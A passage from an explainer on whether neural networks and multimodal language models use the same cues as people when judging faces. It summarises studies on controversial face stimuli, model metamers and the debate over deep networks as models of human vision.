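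*Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports tests of a judgement other than recognition. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, had to choose the more competent-looking of two faces. The faces differed by set amounts in features that people associate with competence. GPT-4o made the expected choice 98% of the time when the difference was largest and 70% when it was smallest. It therefore responds to some of the same features as people when it judges character, at least when those features are taken together. The tests do not show whether it would use them to recognise Anna.

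A more careful test of cues comes from Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, published in March 2026. They showed six models photographs of objects that look like faces and asked what kind of face each one was: human, animal, cartoon, alien or none of these. The main analysis used faces that people had not read as human. The team then repeated the question with the face-like region cut into small tiles and shuffled, with another part of the photograph, and with a plain patch of the region's average colour. The table gives the percentage of "human" answers from two of the models:

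| What the model saw | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Face-like region | 59.0 | 51.2 |
| Same region, shuffled | 25.0 | 59.0 |
| Background | 12.2 | 51.5 |
| Plain colour | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The two models gave similar answers to the original regions, and both differed from people. But LLaVA-1.5 gave fewer "human" answers as the arrangement of the face disappeared, so the arrangement was a cue for it. Qwen2-VL gave just as many "human" answers without the arrangement, and when asked to describe 20 plain patches, it described a person in every one.

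The result also depended on the wording of the question. When the team listed only the names of the categories, without explaining that each was a kind of face, LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" for 11.0% of the face-like regions and 16.8% of the backgrounds. When the team mentioned in the question that the picture might contain a face-like pattern, it answered "human" for 96.2% of the face-like regions and for every shuffled region. The arrangement of the face was therefore a cue under only one of the three wordings.

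All six models date from 2024 or earlier and most are small, so larger models from 2026 may behave differently, but they would need the same check. Unlike FaceNet, a multimodal model receives a question as well as a photograph, so an experimenter comparing its cues with a person's has to ask both the same question.

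## What happens on faces chosen to make rival models disagree?

On an ordinary set of faces, models of human face perception that work in very different ways may all predict people's judgements well. Some researchers therefore design faces for which the models make different predictions, then test which model's predictions match people's judgements. Similarly, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL seemed to respond to face-like objects in much the same way until researchers shuffled the pictures.

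### Sixteen models and 232 pairs of faces

In *Face dissimilarity judgments are predicted by representational distance*, Jozwik, O'Keeffe and colleagues (2022) tested how well various models predict how alike two faces look. The faces came from the Basel Face Model, a graphics program built from three-dimensional scans of 200 adults. The program represents a face as two lists of numbers, one for shape and one for texture, and changing the numbers produces a new face.

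The team chose 232 pairs of faces that ranged from identical to extremely different. Twenty-six people dragged the pairs up or down a large touchscreen, eight at a time, to show how different the two faces in each pair looked. The 16 models included a comparison of raw pixels, several deep neural networks, and the distance between two faces in the Basel program's lists of numbers, which can be calculated without an image.

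VGG-Face predicted the judgements best, but a much older kind of statistical model of face shape and texture was not reliably worse, and only those two beat the Basel distance. Six months later, 15 of the participants judged a new set of faces. VGG-Face again predicted the judgements best, but it was not reliably better than a network trained on objects or than GIST, a simple summary of the edges in an image. Jozwik and colleagues concluded that no single model was best. A weighted combination of all 16 models did no better than the best one alone, so the models mostly predicted the same part of people's judgements.

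Models that used only the distances between points such as the eyes and mouth, or the ratios of those distances, did poorly. Spacing alone is therefore not enough to explain which faces look alike to people.

### Why ordinary faces hide the differences

Features of real faces tend to vary together, as hair length and jaw shape do between men and women, so models that measure different things can still rank random pairs of faces in much the same order. Networks are also flexible enough that several may learn to give the same answers about images like those they were trained on and differ only on unusual ones.

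The faces in the 2022 study also all looked straight ahead in the same light. Jozwik and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to reject models that work from the image. For example, a model that compares pixels would do badly if one head were turned, but the study included no turned heads. Many wrong models could therefore pass the test.

### How to make controversial faces

*Controversial stimuli* are test items chosen or built so that rival models make different predictions about them. A researcher could search a large collection of photographs for suitable pairs. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, instead used computer-generated faces and altered them until six networks disagreed. Their procedure runs as follows:

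1. Generate 144 random faces and arrange them in 72 pairs, in groups of six pairs.
2. Let one of the six networks play the part of a person. The distance between its responses to the two faces in a pair serves as its judgement of how different they are.
3. Measure how well a second copy of that network predicts these judgements, and how well the best of the five rivals does. The copy has had the same training but began from different random settings.
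4. Subtract the rival's score from the copy's score to get the copy's lead, *x*, and convert the lead into the value −e^(−10*x*).
5. Repeat this with every network, and every layer of each network, in the part of the person, and average the values.
6. Alter the faces slightly in the direction that raises the average, then return to step 2. Stop when the average no longer improves, or after 1,000 rounds.

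The second copy guards against disagreement that doesn't come from differences in training. Two networks trained identically can still respond differently to a strange image because their random starting points differ. If the procedure selected images for disagreement alone, it might choose ones like these, and people's answers to them would reveal little about the effects of training.

The formula in step 4 gives the most weight to the networks that are hardest to tell apart. Suppose the copy's score is 0.8 and the best rival's is 0.9. The lead is −0.1 and the value is −e^1, or about −2.72. Changing the faces so that the lead becomes 0.1 raises the value to −e^(−1), or about −0.37, a gain of 2.35. Increasing the lead further, to 0.6, adds only another 0.37.

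Without limits, the procedure would soon produce caricatures or images that are hardly faces. The team restricted every number describing a Basel face to within two standard deviations of the average. For more realistic images, it lowered the score whenever a separate program gave the image a low rating as a face. The team made 36 sets of each kind. Before choosing 12 to keep, it discarded sets with visible flaws and, as the 2025 model-recovery study did, used simulations to check how often the analysis identified the right network.

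### Six networks with one design

All six networks had the same 16-layer design, called VGG-16, and differed in their training:

| Network | Training images | What it learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Photo identifier | Real photographs of faces | Say which of 8,631 people a photograph shows |
| Synthetic identifier | Basel faces | Say which of 8,631 invented people an image shows |
| Photo autoencoder | Real photographs of faces | Compress an image and rebuild it |
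| Synthetic autoencoder | Basel faces | Compress an image and rebuild it |
| Inverse renderer | Basel faces | Work out the shape, texture, expression, pose and lighting that produced an image |
| Object classifier | Photographs of objects | Sort images into 1,000 categories |

Only the two identifiers are face networks. The inverse renderer represents the idea that people see a face by working out which things in the world produced the image.

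Guo and colleagues tested the networks on three families of faces. The first was Basel faces seen from the front. In the second, the two heads in each pair faced 45 degrees apart. The third came from StyleGAN3, a program that generates realistic pictures of people who do not exist. These pictures include hair, backgrounds and varied lighting. For each family, the team made 12 random sets and 12 controversial ones.

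Twelve people judged each of the 72 sets, which makes 864 participants. Each participant saw six pairs at a time and placed them on a vertical scale from "same person" to the most dissimilar pair on the screen. The team then compared the participant's order with each network's order by means of *Spearman's rank correlation*. If *d* is the difference between the two ranks of a pair, then for *n* pairs without ties

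ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)],

which for six pairs is 1 − Σ*d*²/35. Suppose a participant ranks the pairs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and a network ranks the same pairs 3, 1, 2, 6, 4, 5. The squared differences are 4, 1, 1, 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 12, so ρ is 0.66. A network that reversed the participant's order would score −1.

The team did not fit any weights to the human answers, which removes one way a wrong network can score best. It still had to choose a layer from each network, and for each participant it used the layer that best predicted the answers of the other 11 people who saw the same faces. It also used the average ranking of those 11 people to estimate the noise ceiling.

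### The winner changes with the faces

The table lists the networks that no other network reliably beat, and how far the best score fell below the noise ceiling. The gaps are on the transformed scale that the team used for its statistics, where correlations of 0.30 and 0.67 are 0.5 apart.

| Faces | Selection | Networks that no other reliably beat | Smallest gap to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
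| Basel, frontal | Random | All six | 0.14 |
| Basel, frontal | Controversial | Inverse renderer, object classifier, photo autoencoder, photo identifier | 0.25 |
| Basel, turned | Random | Inverse renderer, synthetic identifier, photo autoencoder, object classifier | 0.50 |
| Basel, turned | Controversial | Photo autoencoder, inverse renderer | 0.47 |
| Realistic | Random | Photo identifier | 0.42 |
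| Realistic | Controversial | Object classifier, photo identifier | 0.52 |

On random frontal faces, none of the 15 pairwise comparisons between networks showed a reliable difference, which agrees with the 2022 result. On controversial frontal faces, the synthetic identifier and the synthetic autoencoder matched human judgements less well than the other four networks. The synthetic identifier's result was not due to a failure to learn its task, since it identified the invented people correctly 99.95% of the time, compared with 95.7% for the photo identifier on real people. Yet the photo identifier was closer to human judgements, even though the test faces were the kind the synthetic identifier had trained on.

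Turning the heads changed the ranking of the models. The photo identifier, the network in the study most like FaceNet, was now one of the two worst on both random and controversial faces. Guo and colleagues suggest that such networks rely on cues that depend on viewing angle. This is surprising because, in experiments by Abudarham and her colleagues, training on faces made a network more tolerant of turned heads. But a network can be tolerant enough to identify people and still rank pairs of turned heads differently from human observers. The photo identifier may also have been at a disadvantage because Basel faces have no hair, one of the critical features in Abudarham's experiments.

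The photo identifier did better on realistic faces, beating all five rivals on the random sets. On the controversial sets, it and the object classifier beat the other four models. The photo autoencoder, which had been one of the two best on controversial turned heads, was among the worst. Daube and colleagues had also found that autoencoders predicted people's judgements of synthetic faces well. The results on realistic faces suggest that this success may not extend to pictures with more varied hair, lighting and backgrounds.

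All six networks fell reliably short of the noise ceiling in all six conditions. On frontal faces, choosing controversial faces increased the best network's gap to the ceiling from 0.14 to 0.25. But with turned heads the gap was already 0.50 on random faces, and controversial faces did not increase it. Harder viewing conditions therefore exposed the networks' shared failures at least as well as controversial faces. Controversial faces were more useful for telling the networks apart. For example, the inverse renderer's lead over the synthetic autoencoder on turned heads grew from 0.07 on random faces to 0.31 on controversial ones.

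### Does the training goal explain the results?

When Guo and colleagues combined the six conditions, the inverse renderer, the photo identifier and the object classifier did best, with no reliable difference among them. They suggest that human face perception may be suited both to working out the causes of a face's appearance and to ignoring irrelevant variation, such as changes in lighting. The tasks of all three networks favour discounting lighting, because the inverse renderer has to separate the light from the face, and the other two have to give the same answer about a person or an object in different photographs. An autoencoder has to reproduce the whole image, including the lighting.

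Familiarity with the test images could also explain the results. The inverse renderer had trained on Basel faces and did particularly well on them, while the photo identifier had trained on real photographs and did best on realistic faces. The team acknowledges that it trained only one kind of network for each goal and did not combine every goal with every set of training images. For instance, it did not train an inverse renderer on photographs.

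But familiarity cannot fully explain the results. The synthetic autoencoder was trained on the same Basel images as the inverse renderer but did much worse on controversial Basel faces. The two networks also had the same design, so the difference probably came from what they had to learn.

The object classifier predicted similarity judgements as well as any network in the study, although it never learned to tell one person from another. Abudarham's team found that a network trained on objects was less sensitive to the critical features than one trained on faces. A network's success at predicting how alike two faces look to people is therefore weak evidence that it identifies people by the same cues.

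Similarity and identity are different questions for people as well. Two sisters may look very alike without being mistaken for each other, and a person may look quite different after an illness but still be recognisable. In the 2022 study, participants also marked the point on the screen below which the two faces in a pair seemed to belong to one person, and they often placed visibly different faces below it. Guo and colleagues compared only the order of the pairs, so a network could match a participant's order perfectly and yet put the boundary between "same" and "different" somewhere else. The faces were also unfamiliar to everyone, whereas the faces people recognise are often ones they know well.

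Another limit is that the networks share one design. This allowed the team to isolate the effects of training, but it does not show whether a vision transformer or a *recurrent* network, which can pass information back from later layers to earlier ones as the brain does, would do better with the same training. The faces are also controversial only for these six networks. A seventh might give the same judgements as one of the six on every pair and still work differently.

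The layer that best matched people's judgements also varied with the type of face. Middle layers did best for frontal faces and late layers for realistic ones. For turned heads, some networks did best in early layers and others in late ones. Guo and colleagues conclude that no single layer of these networks corresponds to the representation behind people's judgements, and suggest that people may draw on both earlier and later stages of visual processing. If so, a researcher who tests only one family of faces could easily find a "human-like" layer that fails on another family.

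### Changes that only one of them notices

Controversial faces show which of several networks is closest to people. Researchers can also look for images on which people disagree with a single network. This disagreement can happen in two ways.

In one case, the network responds to something that people ignore, such as the imperceptible changes to an image that led a network to classify a panda as a gibbon. Such a network uses at least one cue that people don't, though it may share many others with them.

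In the other, the network ignores something that people notice. Colour scientists call lights *metamers* if they are physically different but look the same, such as a pure yellow and a suitable mixture of red and green. A *model metamer* is an image that produces almost the same response in a network as another image, although they may look quite different to people. In the example of the twins, suppose the second network does not respond to the mole on Ella's cheek. A photograph of Ella and a copy without the mole would then be metamers for that network, but her father would see the difference at once.

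To make a model metamer, a researcher alters one image until a chosen layer of the model responds to it as it does to a different target image. Feather and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* to show that people and networks ignore different things. Guo and colleagues tried it with faces while developing their procedure. They altered random StyleGAN3 faces until a late layer of the inverse renderer responded much as it did to a target face. How closely the results resembled the target depended on which of StyleGAN3's internal descriptions of a face they adjusted. They used this test only to choose a description to work with, and did not test people's responses to the images.

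To share all of a person's cues, a network would have to respond to the same changes as the person and ignore the same changes, so passing only one of these two tests is not enough. Tiny changes would rarely alter the output of a network that ignored nearly everything in a photograph, but it would have a vast number of metamers that people could tell apart. A network that responded to every pixel would have few metamers, but slight changes might easily alter its output.

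### Has good prediction been mistaken for a shared mechanism?

In 2023, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published a debate about what such failures mean. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argued that researchers had called neural networks the best models of human vision because they predict behaviour and brain activity well, but that a mechanism quite unlike ours can also produce good predictions. Their article is mainly about recognising objects, but the argument applies equally to faces.

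Experiments that compare people with networks can be *prediction-based* or *controlled*. In a prediction-based experiment, researchers collect people's responses to many varied images and give each network an overall score for how well it predicts them. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one property of the images to test a hypothesis. For example, they might give a picture of a cat the texture of an elephant's skin. People call the result a cat, which shows that they rely mainly on shape, whereas many networks rely on texture. An overall score could not have revealed this difference, because shape and texture usually occur together.

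Averaging can also discard the useful part of a controlled experiment. The Brain-Score ranking includes data from a study that altered images in 17 ways to find out how networks classify objects, but it averages each network's results over all 17. The ranking's scores were also unstable. One network scored 0.783 on one set of recordings from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and ranked in the top ten, but it scored 0.245 on another set and ranked below 110th. A high rank also did not mean that a network made mistakes on the same pictures as people. For objects reduced to their edges, the error consistency between people and the ten highest-ranked networks was only 0.17, where 0 is chance.

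Bowers and colleagues add that researchers can't work out from a low score what to change. If a network falls short of the noise ceiling, the fault could lie in its design, its training images or its task. Such rankings also exclude any theory that cannot take a photograph as input, even if it explains experimental results that the networks do not.

In *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) replied that researchers use networks to state hypotheses about vision, much as they might use equations. A network's failure counts against the hypothesis it expresses and helps researchers find a better one. They also stress that a network, unlike a verbal theory, performs the task and makes a prediction for any image. In their view, an ideal model would explain both controlled experiments and responses to natural images.

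In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers and colleagues replied that nobody had claimed that one network's failure refutes all networks. They had recommended further work on networks, alongside other kinds of model, and objected only to exaggerated claims of similarity. They also noted that controlled experiments had revealed two weaknesses that Golan and colleagues credit with driving progress, the reliance on texture and the sensitivity to tiny changes. They said nobody had yet solved the sensitivity to tiny changes.

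The dispute extended to the inversion effect for upside-down faces, which Yovel and Abudarham cited as a success for networks. Bowers and colleagues objected that networks trained to identify as many birds as faces show equally large effects for both. Most studies of people find a larger effect for faces, even among experts on the category being compared with faces. Yovel's explanation is that birdwatchers are still more expert at faces than at birds. That may be right, but without independent evidence of how expert they are, the same explanation could be used to explain away any mismatch between networks and people.

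Golan and colleagues are right that one network's failure can be informative without discrediting every network. But a network can implement a false hypothesis about human recognition as easily as a true one, so the success of networks in general is not evidence that a particular one works as people do. A claim that people and a network use the same cues must specify the network and its training, and must rest on a test that the network could fail.

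Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte contributed to the reply and later helped make the controversial faces. That later study meets some of the criticism because it held the networks' design constant while changing their training, turned the heads, and chose faces that could prove each network wrong. But it still gave each network an average score over many pairs. When the photo identifier disagreed with people about a pair, nobody established whether the cause was the jaw, the eyebrows or the shading. An experimenter could take such a pair, change one feature at a time, and see which change brings the network and people into agreement.

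In a more recent criticism, *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* (Kieval, 2026) argues that a general-purpose network design with few theoretical constraints is not enough to represent something scientifically. VGG-16 is such a design, and engineers developed it to classify images rather than to explain human vision. In the study of controversial faces, the theory lies mostly in what each network had to learn. The inverse renderer tests the idea that people work out the shape and lighting behind an image. It is harder to say what idea about face perception the object classifier tests, although its combined score was just as good.
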